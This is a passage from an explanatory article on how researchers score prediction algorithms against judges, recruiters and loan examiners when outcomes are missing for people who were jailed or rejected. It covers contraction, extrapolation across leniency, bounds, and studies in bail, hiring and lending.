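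A second test follows the same judge across courthouses, months and days of the week, which avoids comparing the skill of different judges. When a judge's release rate was 10 percentage points above their usual level, misconduct among released defendants with the same predicted risk was 0.1 points higher, with a standard error of 0.1. Kleinberg and colleagues expected misconduct to fall if judges used private information well, presumably because judges would release more people on days when defendants were safer than their records suggested. But if a judge just relaxed the standard that day, misconduct would rise. These effects could offset each other, so the test isn't decisive either, though the estimate is precise enough to rule out a large net effect in either direction.

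### Letting the algorithm release people as well

Contraction alone simulates a warning system that can only add people to jail. The researchers calculated that if judges obeyed every warning, jailing one more defendant in every hundred would reduce misconduct by nearly 5%. Most courts would also want to know whom they could safely release, so the study's best-known results come from a larger simulation in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and makes every decision.

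In the published version, Kleinberg and colleagues report that this policy could reduce misconduct by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in misconduct. The 2017 working paper's abstract gives 24.8% and 42.0%. Per 1,000 defendants, the first option would cut the number who miss court from about 113 to about 85, and the second would cut the number in jail from 264 to about 153. The researchers also found that every category of crime would fall, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in jail.

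For these figures, unlike in contraction, the algorithm releases some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers assumed that these people would have the same misconduct rate as released defendants with similar records. They estimated the rates from a separate part of the data, so that the algorithm wouldn't get credit for errors it shared with the estimates. But the rates could still be too low if the judges used private information well, as in the earlier example of the relative in court.

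Kleinberg and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem is limited here. One is that most of the gain came from jailing risky people whom the judges had released, and whose outcomes are therefore on record. They found this by breaking the change of policy into small steps that alternated between jailing one of these people and releasing someone the judges had jailed.

The other is a deliberately pessimistic calculation. At each level of predicted risk, it keeps the algorithm's estimate for the share of defendants whom the most lenient judges release, and assumes that the rest are riskier than the algorithm predicts. The most extreme version assumes that everyone the most lenient judges would jail would miss court if released. Even then, 58.3% of the reduction in misconduct and 44.2% of the reduction in jailing remain, which leaves roughly 14% less misconduct or 19% fewer people in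 jail. The lenient judges are very unlikely to be that accurate, so these cautious figures are better evidence than the headline numbers that the algorithm improves on the judges.

The evidence also counted against several other explanations for the result. The algorithm did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads, so a few poor judges can't account for it. In case full jails had constrained the judges, the researchers made the algorithm match the city's actual release rate in every three-month period, which made little difference. The gains also didn't shrink when they trained it on cases up to 2012 and tested it on cases from early 2013.

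The researchers also repeated the simulation on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009, counting both missed hearings and new arrests as misconduct. The estimated gains were smaller, at 18.8% less misconduct or 24.5% fewer people jailed. These results are weaker support than they may seem because the national data don't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't use contraction and had to rely on imputation.

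In all these simulations, the algorithm decides alone. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such a tool as an aid, and they say that only a trial could show how judges would respond to it.

### The predicted judge

To find out why the judges did so poorly, the researchers trained a second algorithm to predict what a judge would do with each defendant. They trained it on the same recorded features, but not on whether anyone missed court. They then used this "predicted judge" in place of the risk algorithm. They started with the people the most lenient judges had released and jailed first those it predicted a judge was most likely to jail.

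The predicted judge did better than the real ones. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth, which reduced misconduct by 9.9%. The predicted judge could have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 4.7 points. That is 1.9 points less than the judges needed, and half the improvement that the risk algorithm made. With the full 6.6-point increase, the predicted judge could have reduced misconduct by 13.4%.

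The predicted judge does better than the judges it copies, despite having less information and no knowledge of outcomes, because it is consistent. If a judge jails 70% of defendants who have missed three hearings and 20% of those who have missed none, the predicted judge jails everyone in the first group before anyone in the second. It leaves out whatever made the judge depart from the usual pattern in a particular case, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's mood. Because leaving those things out improves the results, they must on balance have made the judges' predictions worse. Psychologists have called this effect "judgmental bootstrapping" since at least the early 1970s.

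Part of the improvement might have come from training the model on many judges' cases, which averages out individual judges' errors. So the researchers also trained separate models on the cases of single judges who had each heard at least 5,000, and these models also did better than the judges' actual decisions.

Judges were most inconsistent in the riskiest cases. They treated low-risk defendants much alike, but the predicted chance of jail varied widely among defendants with similarly high risk. This is surprising if one expects experts to struggle more with middling cases than with extreme ones.

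Private information could still help judges in some cases despite this result. A judge may learn something useful from a remark by the defence lawyer but still do worse overall if the defendant's clothes or eye contact cause larger errors in other cases. The comparison also measures only court attendance, so a judge who departed from the pattern to keep a parent at home would look noisy whether or not the decision was wise.

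### Criticism and later work

Contraction can't evaluate a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judges do. In New York, the most lenient fifth of judges still jailed 17.1% of defendants, and the comparison excludes those people. Contraction also scores the algorithm using only the lenient judges' cases, so the estimate could be very imprecise in a court with one unusually lenient judge and a small caseload. Pooling a fifth of the judges, as the New York study did, makes the estimate more precise but lowers the starting release rate.

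Another problem is that contraction measures the combined performance of the algorithm and the lenient judges. How well this approximates the algorithm's performance alone depends on whether the algorithm would jail the same people those judges jailed. Chen and colleagues call contraction a "heuristic" method. They instead treat the assignment of decision-makers as an instrument with many values, which makes explicit what researchers can and can't learn from the data about the missing outcomes.

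Causal modelling, another alternative, treats a judge's refusal to release a defendant as evidence about that defendant. If a judge who releases almost everyone jails a person with a clean record, that person probably had some unfavourable feature missing from the files, and the true risk is likely to be higher than the record suggests. The same refusal by a very strict judge would be weaker evidence. The researcher fits a model of how recorded features, unrecorded features and each judge's leniency produce decisions and outcomes, uses it to predict what the jailed defendants would have done if released, and scores the algorithm on the completed data. This method uses every judge's cases and can evaluate release rates above that of the most lenient judge. However, its results depend on the model, including its assumptions about unrecorded features, whereas contraction relies on outcomes that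 actually occurred.

Researchers still cite contraction for that reason. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes it as a way to avoid filling in all the missing outcomes, but the paper has a different aim. Doctors sometimes withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, and nobody can then observe whether the patient would have recovered. The paper uses experts' opinions of how such patients would have fared in place of the missing outcomes, so its results depend on those experts.

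Later work on bail has shifted from judges who decided without the new algorithm to judges who can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that judges in one such study overrode the recommendation for 12% of the low-risk defendants whom the algorithm would have released and 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it would have detained. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done without them. This result compares judges using the algorithm with the algorithm alone, at the judges' existing release rates, so it requires outcomes for people whom the judges jailed but the algorithm would have released. Contraction can't provide these outcomes, so the researchers had to estimate them from the differences between quasi-randomly assigned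 judges.

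## How can the missing outcomes be estimated or bounded?

Researchers can't know what each jailed defendant would have done if released, but they only need an average to score an algorithm. If an algorithm releases everyone whose risk score is at or below some cutoff, its misconduct rate is the average risk of that group. Researchers can estimate this average by extending the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, or bound it by calculating the lowest and highest values consistent with the data.

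### Three judges and one cutoff

Suppose a court assigns defendants at random to three judges, and 85% of the defendants score at or below the cutoff. The table covers only this 85%.

| | Released | Offended, of those released | Released and offended, per 1,000 | Jailed, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict judge | 70% | 12% | 84 | 300 |
| Middle judge | 80% | 14% | 112 | 200 |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 16% | 144 | 100 |

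The misconduct rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 percentage points that the release rate rises. If the trend continues, the misconduct rate reaches 18% when a judge releases everyone, which is the extrapolated estimate of the group's average risk.

Bounds don't use the trend. Of every 1,000 people in the group, the lenient judge released 900, of whom 144 offended. If none of the 100 people in jail would have offended, the group's average risk is 14.4%, and if all of them would have, it is 24.4%. For a judge who releases a share R of the group and sees a misconduct rate M among those released, the average risk μ must satisfy

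R × M ≤ μ ≤ R × M + (1 − R).

Extrapolation and bounds can support different conclusions. The algorithm would release 85% of all defendants. Suppose a fourth judge also releases 85% of all defendants, though not the same ones, and 19% of them offend. Extrapolating along the straight line implies that 36 of the lenient judge's 100 detainees would have offended, which puts the algorithm's rate at 18%, lower than the fourth judge's. The bounds don't show which does better, because they also allow for more than 46 of those detainees offending, and the algorithm would then do worse.

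### Why every judge's trend leads to the same number

Random assignment gives each judge's caseload the same average risk:

P(Y\* = 1 | score below the cutoff, judge j) = P(Y\* = 1 | score below the cutoff).

The judges' recorded misconduct rates differ only because each judge releases a different selection of people. As a judge's release rate approaches 100%, there is less selection, so the recorded rate must approach the average misconduct rate that all the judges' caseloads share.

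Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, explain this with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, and whose records would therefore give the answer directly. New York had no such judge, so they extrapolated the trend among judges with high release rates. They describe their method as closest to that of Hull (2020), a paper on estimating hospital quality that draws on older econometric work on "identification at infinity".

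The calculation with two patent examiners needed monotonicity because it attributed the whole difference in outcomes to the extra applications that the lenient examiner granted. Extrapolation uses only each judge's release rate and misconduct rate, so we don't have to identify the extra people a lenient judge releases. Suppose two judges both release 80% of the group, and 13% of the people released by one judge offend, compared with 15% for the other. Monotonicity rules this out, because two judges with the same release rate would have to release the same people. The extrapolated estimate is still 18%, because the line passes between the two judges at 14%.

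Extrapolation also covers more people than comparing two judges, which gives only the risk of the compliers. It estimates the average risk for everyone below the cutoff, including those whom every judge jails. But researchers have to assume that the average relationship between release rates and misconduct rates keeps the same form up to a release rate of 100%.

### How the line can mislead

No judge in the example releases more than 90% of the group, so the data don't show how many of the last 10% would offend. The middle judge releases 100 more people than the strict judge, which adds 28 offenders. The lenient judge releases another 100, which adds 32. Extending the straight line gives 36 for the final 100. This estimate would be too low if these 100 include many people whom all the judges jail for an obvious reason, such as a threat against a witness. If 70 of them would have offended,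 the average risk for the whole group is 21.4%, and the fourth judge does better than the algorithm after all.

Differences in skill can also tilt the line. This isn't a problem if strict and lenient judges are equally skilled on average. But if the lenient judge is unusually good at spotting dangerous people, so that only 15% of that judge's releases offend, the best-fitting line reaches 16.7% at a release rate of 100% instead of 18%, although the defendants are the same. Skill can't affect the true figure at that point, because everyone is released. The line still extends the lenient judge's advantage that far, which makes the algorithm look better than it is.

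Chance errors have the same effect, and the judges nearest to full release influence the estimate most. In this example, a one-point error in the lenient judge's misconduct rate moves the estimate by 1.3 points. Both problems shrink when a court has many judges who release nearly all of the group.

### From average risk to a judge's mistakes

Knowing the average risk also lets researchers calculate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. If 180 of every 1,000 people in the group would offend, the lenient judge released 144 of them, or 80%, and 756 of the 820 who would not offend, or 92%. Researchers can't calculate either percentage from the judge's own records, because those records don't show how many of the people in jail would have offended.

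Arnold and colleagues used this step to study racial discrimination in New York. The release rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants, but this gap might have reflected differences in risk that the files don't record. So they extrapolated the average risk for each race separately and compared the release rates of white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. By their most conservative estimate, a gap of 4.2 points remained, or 62% of the original gap. They report that the finding holds under different ways of extrapolating.

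### Judges who can overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applies extrapolation to a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it. The NBER summary of how often judges overrule the algorithm is based on this study.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm is a simple points system based on facts such as prior convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest. It recommends jail for the highest-scoring 15.5% of defendants. Judges also receive a report with details missing from the score, including whether the defendant is homeless and whether a pretrial officer considers them a threat. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. Misconduct means missing court or being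 arrested again.

Judges rotate through shifts, so the researchers compared judges within the same shift and period. Within those groups, defendants' recorded features were not significantly related to their judge's leniency.

A judge may overrule the algorithm because of a disagreement about who is dangerous, or simply because the judge wants to release more people than the algorithm does. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 90% of defendants, they raise the algorithm's cutoff until it also releases 90%, and calculate

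difference for judge j = judge j's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at judge j's release rate.

The difference is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers a different cutoff. It is positive if the judge's departures from the ranking make the decisions less accurate.

The judges' own rates come directly from the records. For the algorithm's rates, the researchers repeated the extrapolation at nine cutoffs and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows five of the nine cutoffs. The last column uses a local version of the line, which gives more weight to the judges closest to full release.

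| Share the algorithm would release | Estimated misconduct rate, straight line | Estimated misconduct rate, local line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 69.4% | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| 79.9% | 13.0% | 12.1% |
| 84.5% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| 92.1% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| 100% | 14.7% | 13.5% |

At the same release rates, the judges' misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's (standard error 0.5), or about 15% more misconduct. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same two shares in their 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version.

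They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Random releases would have a misconduct rate equal to the average risk of all defendants, estimated from the straight line at 14.7%. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate, but with 6,505 more people free, the number of offenders over the whole period would have risen from about 5,000 to about 5,600.

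### How much depends on the extrapolation

Without using random assignment, we can learn almost nothing from the study's data about whether the judges or the algorithm decide better. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if every jailed defendant would have offended if released, to 98%, if none would have.

In a more cautious version, Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and allowed the misconduct rate among the remaining defendants to be anything from 0% to 100%. The share of judges who did worse is then between 87% and 90%. The range is narrow because, for the lower cutoffs, at least one judge released everyone in the group. Such a judge needn't be lenient overall, since one who follows the algorithm's advice closely will release nearly all low-scoring defendants and still jail many others.

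The next table shows other versions of the analysis.

| Version | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Local line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Misconduct means missing court only | 76% | 20% |
| Misconduct means a new arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| Misconduct means a violent arrest only | 94% | 92% |
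| Each offence weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |

Most judges do worse than the algorithm in every row. The share who do worse also stays at 74% or higher when the researchers divide defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. The share who do worse than random release varies much more, from 20% to 92%, so the claim that most judges could do better by releasing defendants at random is less certain.

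The study's case counts allow a rough check on the size of the judges' disadvantage. Of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, judges released 28,208 and jailed the other 3,784. About 14.4% of those released offended. The extrapolated rate of 13.8% for the whole group implies that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have offended if released. This lower rate is surprising because the jailed defendants had nearly twice as many prior arrests on average, and 52% were on probation or parole, compared with 18% of those released.

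If 20% of the 3,784 defendants with missing outcomes would have offended instead, the algorithm's misconduct rate at this cutoff would be about 15.1%, and its advantage over the judges would fall from 2.1 points to 0.8. The data don't exclude this, because the standard error on the 13.8% is 0.8 points. But about 27% of the 3,784 would have had to offend for the judges to match the algorithm, which is nearly double the rate among the released. Much of the algorithm's advantage also comes from people whose outcomes are on record. The judges released 3,142 defendants whom the algorithm would have jailed, and about 29% of them offended. The algorithm therefore likely does better on average, though perhaps by less than 2.4 points.

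The judges' records also bear on the assumption behind the line. If judges were equally skilled and released the safest people first, misconduct rates would rise with release rates. Across these 62 judges, they didn't (the fitted slope was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.08). Angelova and colleagues treat this as evidence against monotonicity and in favour of a method that doesn't require it. The result is also consistent with lenient judges being more skilled than strict ones, in which case the line underestimates the misconduct rate at full release.

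### Do some judges really beat the algorithm?

The share of judges with worse results than the algorithm was 75.8% before any correction and 90% after. Many judges had few cases, so chance affected their misconduct rates. If every judge were truly 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm, and chance errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, about a quarter of the judges would still look better than the algorithm.

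The correction estimates the spread of the judges' true differences after allowing for chance errors, and it assumes that these differences follow a bell curve. A second method, without this assumption, puts the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm at 92%. The standard error on the main estimate is 6.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 78% to 100%. The share of judges who beat the algorithm could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to a fifth.

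There is better evidence that judges differ from each other. For the 54 judges with enough cases, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and used the first to predict the second. A judge whose predicted disadvantage was one point larger in the first half had a disadvantage 0.69 points larger in the second, with a standard error of 0.27. Luck alone wouldn't carry over from one half to the other like this. But the test compares judges only with each other, and their differences could persist even if all of them did worse than the algorithm.

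To find out what the better judges do differently, the researchers put 19 judges in a high-skill group and 43 in a low-skill group. A judge counted as high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so even a judge who was probably worse than the algorithm could qualify. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. The researchers used the same data to sort the judges and to compare the groups, so luck probably exaggerates the difference.

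The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts in the score. The researchers trained models to predict each group's decisions from those facts alone, as in the earlier "predicted judge" exercise in New York. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. High-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that private information helped the high-skill judges and misled the low-skill ones, though the same caution about sorting applies.

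Low-skill judges also seemed to react to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed, although the difference between the groups was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). In a survey that 28 judges completed, high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

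A court would find it hard to pick out the better judges in advance. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training didn't predict which group a judge was in. Judges who had been police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group (standard error 11.8), but eight characteristics were tested, so one such result could easily arise by chance.

### What random assignment adds to bounds

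The straight line is the most doubtful part of this method, but researchers can bound the average risk without it. In the three-judge example, suppose a researcher pools the cases and ignores who decided them. With equal caseloads, the judges together jailed 200 of every 1,000 people, and about 113 of those released offended. The average risk could be anywhere from 11.3%, if none of the jailed people would have offended, to 31.3%, if all of them would have.

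Because all three judges drew from the same pool, the average must lie inside each judge's range. Those ranges are 8.4% to 38.4% for the strict judge, 11.2% to 31.2% for the middle judge and 14.4% to 24.4% for the lenient judge. Only values between 14.4% and 24.4% lie in all three, so random assignment has halved the width of the bounds. Here both limits come from the lenient judge's range, but with other numbers the lower limit could come from one judge and the upper limit from another. If the gap between two judges' ranges were too large to be due to chance, either the assignment was not random or the judges affected outcomes other than through release.

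A researcher can narrow the bounds further by assuming a limit on how much private information the judges had. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy developed a general framework for this problem, which they call unobserved confounding, where something missing from the files affects both the decision and the outcome. According to Liu and colleagues' paper on algorithmic frontiers, the framework bounds an algorithm's performance under a choice of restrictions on how decisions were made. Chen and colleagues add that it includes bounds based on an instrument, such as the assignment of judges.

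For example, one could assume that the people the lenient judge jailed are one to three times as risky as those the judge released. Of those released, 16% offended, so between 16 and 48 of the 100 detainees would have offended if released. The average risk is then between 16.0% and 19.2%, a range of 3.2 points instead of the 10 points without this assumption. The lower limit assumes that judges' private information doesn't make their decisions worse than chance, but the findings of Angelova and colleagues give some reason to doubt this.

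Calculating how risky the detainees would have to be to overturn the result is often more useful than assuming an upper limit on their risk. The fourth judge, whose misconduct rate was 19%, does better than the algorithm only if more than 46 of the 100 detainees would have offended, which would make them about 2.9 times as risky as the people released. No statistical method can determine from the records whether they were, but a reader who knows the court can assess whether its judges are perceptive enough to identify people that much riskier.

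### When the data give an exact answer

Under one further condition, the risk can be calculated exactly from the assignment of judges, without fitting a straight line or settling for a range. Among defendants with the same recorded features X, the judge's effect on the chance of release must be unrelated to how risky the defendant really is. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the risk of these defendants. With two judges, it divides the difference in the share of defendants who are released and offend by the difference in the share released. In a leniency design, the same division gives the compliers' average risk, which the formula extends to everyone with the same X. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is right if the condition holds and wrong if it doesn't.

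In the earlier example, defendants with a relative in court offended 10% of the time and the others 50%. If each group makes up half of the defendants with a given record, the average risk is 30%. The lenient judge releases 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. The table shows two possible strict judges.

| | Releases with a relative | Releases without a relative | Risk given by the formula |
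| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict judge A | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Strict judge B | 90% | 20% | 50% |

Judge A is 20 points stricter than the lenient judge towards both groups. The formula gives the correct answer even though both judges use private information. Judge B differs from the lenient judge only in decisions about the riskier group, so the formula returns that group's risk and applies it to everyone.

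Judge B's behaviour is more natural, because judges with different standards should agree about the safest people and disagree about doubtful cases. This makes the condition hard to justify for court decisions. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumptions needed for exact identification overly strong.

Sometimes the data can refute the condition. If the people in the three-judge example all had the same record, comparing the strictest and most lenient judges would give a risk of (14.4 − 8.4) / (90 − 70), or 30%. But the lenient judge's cases alone show that the average risk can't exceed 24.4%, so the formula must be wrong in that example. When the condition fails, Chen and colleagues derive bounds that extend those of the economist Charles Manski to many decision-makers and to outcomes with more than two values. They use these bounds to train a classifier that remains accurate across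 the range of possible outcomes, whereas most earlier work had only tested existing classifiers.

### Results that no missing outcome can reverse

We can sometimes tell which of two decision-makers is better without precise bounds on how well each performs. Liu and colleagues ask when a new algorithm beats an existing one regardless of what the missing outcomes are. They give equal weight to two kinds of mistake, such as releasing someone who would offend and jailing someone who would not.

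The hardest test for the new algorithm is to assume that the existing one was right in every case where the two disagree and the outcome is missing. Cases where they agree don't affect the comparison, as before. For example, suppose they disagree about 100 defendants. Judges released 80 of these, and the outcomes show that the new algorithm was right about 55 and the existing one about 25, a lead of 30. Even if the existing one was right about all 20 of the others, the new algorithm is still ahead by 10, so it certainly makes fewer mistakes.

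Liu and colleagues apply this test to all possible algorithms at once, and require an improvement for each of two groups, such as two races, without widening the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions. They prove that either some way of filling in the missing outcomes makes the existing algorithm impossible to improve on by this standard, or a single new algorithm improves accuracy for both groups under every way of filling them in. If such an algorithm exists, their method finds it and the smallest improvement it guarantees. The method works only if the released defendants of every recorded type include some who offended and some who did not.

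The theorem compares algorithms with each other, and its method doesn't use the assignment of judges. If the existing rule is the judges' own decisions, the test becomes very hard to pass, because it counts every decision to jail someone as correct. In the opening example of 1,000 defendants, the judges' releases led to 120 offenders and the AI's would lead to between 84 and 184, so the AI fails the test.

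Random assignment can allow the same kind of guarantee when the AI is compared with judges. The AI in that example would release 800 people, chosen only by their recorded features. The judges as a whole released 700 of them. But suppose the most lenient judges, who see the same mix of defendants, release 780 of every 800 such people, and 95 of the 780 offend. Then at most 20 outcomes are missing, so between 95 and 115 of the AI's 800 would offend. Even if all 20 offended, the AI would release as many people as the judges do and have fewer offenders.

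## What has been found in hospitals, hiring and lending?

Judges release most defendants, so outcomes are missing for only a minority, but other experts turn down almost everyone. A firm that interviews one applicant in twenty has no outcome for the other nineteen. Even its most generous recruiters interview so few applicants that using the trend across recruiters to estimate what would happen if everyone were interviewed would be guesswork. Researchers in such settings can still ask the narrower question of whether decisions would improve if the experts moved some way towards the AI's ranking.

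### Close cases in two score bands

Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers gives one average for all the compliers, or close cases, but an AI would choose among them. So the researcher sorts every case into bands by the AI's score and makes the comparison within each band.

Suppose a firm assigns applications at random to two recruiters, who use the résumés to decide whom to interview. Each recruiter receives 1,000 applications, of which the AI scores 500 high and 500 low.

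| AI's score | Strict recruiter | Lenient recruiter | Difference | Hire rate of close cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 30 interviews, 6 hires | 50 interviews, 9 hires | 20 interviews, 3 hires | 15% |
| Low | 20 interviews, 3 hires | 40 interviews, 4 hires | 20 interviews, 1 hire | 5% |

The last column divides the extra hires by the extra interviews, as in the earlier comparison of two judges.

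The two recruiters average 70 interviews and 11 hires per 1,000 applications. If the firm applied the lenient recruiter's standard to high scorers and the strict recruiter's standard to low scorers, it would hold 50 + 20 = 70 interviews and make 9 + 3 = 12 hires. That is one more hire from the same number of interviews, calculated entirely from recorded outcomes. The result holds even if the recruiters use private information, because they still choose whom to interview within each band. However, the last column gives the hire rate for close cases only if monotonicity holds within each band.

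The example shows the direction of an improvement, but not what would happen if the AI replaced the recruiters. On its own, the AI might interview the 70 applicants with the highest scores. Most of them could be among the 450 high scorers whom even the lenient recruiter turned down, and nobody knows how those applicants would have done.

The method only requires the AI's score for each past case, so it would work with any kind of model. The hiring, lending and heart attack studies below used regressions and decision trees fitted to records from before 2020.

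### Résumé screening

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters reject about 95% of applicants based on the online form alone. The company hires about a tenth of those it interviews. The outcome studied is whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed.

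The firm assigns applicants to recruiters at random. For jobs of the same type, level and location, a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency interviewed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. The close-case comparison uses about 37,700 applications from recruiters who had each screened at least 50.

Li and colleagues built two algorithms. The "supervised" one ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The "exploration" one adds a bonus for applicants unlike those in its training data, because the firm would learn more from interviewing them. The table compares close cases in the lower and upper halves of each algorithm's scores, with standard errors in parentheses. The offer rows use versions of the algorithms trained to predict offers.

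| Close cases | Lower half | Upper half | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hired, supervised | 5.6% (1.3) | 8.5% (2.3) | 2.9 |
| Hired, exploration | 6.3% (1.2) | 8.5% (2.6) | 2.2 |
| Offered a job, supervised | 11.1% (2.5) | 18.3% (3.3) | 7.2 |
| Offered a job, exploration | 10.8% (2.2) | 16.8% (3.4) | 6.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the firm would hire more of its interviewees if recruiters followed either algorithm in close cases. All four differences support this conclusion, but only weakly. If we treat the two halves as independent, the differences in hire rates have standard errors of nearly 3 points, about as large as the differences themselves. The differences in offer rates have standard errors of about 4 points and are stronger evidence, but they still fall short of the usual threshold for significance.

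Li and colleagues estimate that if an algorithm fully replaced recruiters in choosing whom to interview, the firm would hire 32% of the applicants chosen by the supervised algorithm and 27% of those chosen by the exploration algorithm, compared with 10% of those chosen by recruiters. For these estimates, they assumed that applicants who weren't interviewed would have done as well as similar applicants who were.

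That assumption is more plausible here than in bail, because recruiters see little that the algorithm doesn't. For example, they can see which university an applicant attended, while the algorithm gets only its rank and type. Li and colleagues also used the random assignment to check whether recruiters had useful information that the algorithm lacked. If recruiters were good at picking people, strict ones should interview a stronger group and see a larger share of them hired. But strict recruiters' interviewees were no more likely to be hired than lenient recruiters' were. This is reassuring, although the same pattern could appear if the strict recruiters happened to be less skilled.

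The outcomes are known for applicants who were interviewed. Li and colleagues trained another model to imitate the recruiters, much like the "predicted judge" in New York, and had it and the supervised algorithm each pick the better half of the interviewees. Where the two disagreed, the firm had hired 17% of the algorithm's picks and 7% of the imitation model's. So the algorithm seems to rank applicants better, but a threefold gain from fully replacing the recruiters depends on applicants whom nobody interviewed.

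The two algorithms would also select groups with different racial and ethnic makeups. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the recruiters' choices, 4.2% of the supervised algorithm's and 24.3% of the exploration algorithm's. These figures have no missing data, because the firm records race or ethnicity whether or not it interviews the applicant.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an experiment at a company hiring software engineers. The company's algorithm overrode recruiters at random, so some candidates whom recruiters would have rejected got interviews, which supplied outcomes that would otherwise have been missing. These candidates were 14% more likely to pass and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. The gains came mostly from unusual candidates whom recruiters had treated inconsistently in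 the past. Cowgill argues that this inconsistency allowed the algorithm to learn, because a firm that always rejected such people would have no record of how they perform.

### Loans

The same comparison works if the researcher sorts cases by a recorded trait instead of an AI's score. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues did this in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), using 45,507 applications to a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom. Within each branch, the lender assigns first-time applicants by blind rotation to loan examiners of the same nationality. Examiners can accept or refuse an application but can't set the loan amount or interest rate.

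Among close cases, the lender earned £570 more in long-run profit from immigrants than from people born in the UK, and £347 more from older applicants than from younger ones. It would therefore have gained by accepting more immigrants and older people at the margin. But when Dobbie and colleagues measured default on the first loan instead of profit, they found no significant difference between the groups.

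The study used contraction to compare the examiners with an algorithm, starting from the loans that the most lenient fifth of examiners had approved. The next most lenient fifth refused another 8.5% of applicants. The table compares the effect of those refusals with the effect the same number would have had if an algorithm or the lender's existing credit score had chosen them.

| Who chooses the extra refusals | Change in default rate (points) | Change in profit per applicant |
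| --- | --- | --- |
| Examiners | −2.3 | −£29 |
| Algorithm | −4.8 | +£38 |
| Credit score | −0.5 | +£9 |

The algorithm reduced defaults twice as much as the examiners did, so Dobbie and colleagues' description of the examiners as nearly as effective seems generous. The examiners still did far better than the credit score. On profit, they did worse than random refusals would have, probably because the lender judges them on short-run results such as first-loan default, and some customers who miss early payments are eventually profitable. Dobbie and colleagues estimate that the lender would earn about 61% more per applicant if the algorithm decided the marginal cases, and over 21% more when they count all applicants.

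Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi (2022) took a similar approach to immigration detention in the United States. According to Chen and colleagues, they used machine learning and the quasi-random assignment of detainees to prisons with different release rates to compare strict and lenient detention practices. The variation is between prisons, which may differ in more than their release rates.

### When the decision changes the outcome

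In lending and hiring, as in bail, the only missing outcome is what would have happened if someone who was refused had been accepted. We know the outcome of a refusal, because a lender makes no profit or loss on an applicant it turns down, and a firm doesn't hire someone it never interviewed.

Medicine is different because patients can live or die whether or not doctors test them for a heart attack. A test shows whether an artery is blocked, but it can also change the outcome by leading to treatment. Let Y(1) be 1 if a patient would die within a year with the test and 0 otherwise, and let Y(0) be the same measure without the test. The benefit of testing is Y(0) − Y(1), but the records never contain both values for the same patient.

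Missing outcomes are easier to deal with in hospitals than in bail decisions in one way, because untested patients still have later health records. A patient who collapses a week after going home probably needed attention. A jailed defendant's file contains no comparable evidence of what the defendant would have done if released.

It also makes the problem harder, because knowing that a patient's risk is high is no longer enough to decide what to do. A patient may be very likely to have a blocked artery but too frail for the treatment, so an algorithm that ranks patients perfectly by risk could rank them badly by how much they would gain from a test.

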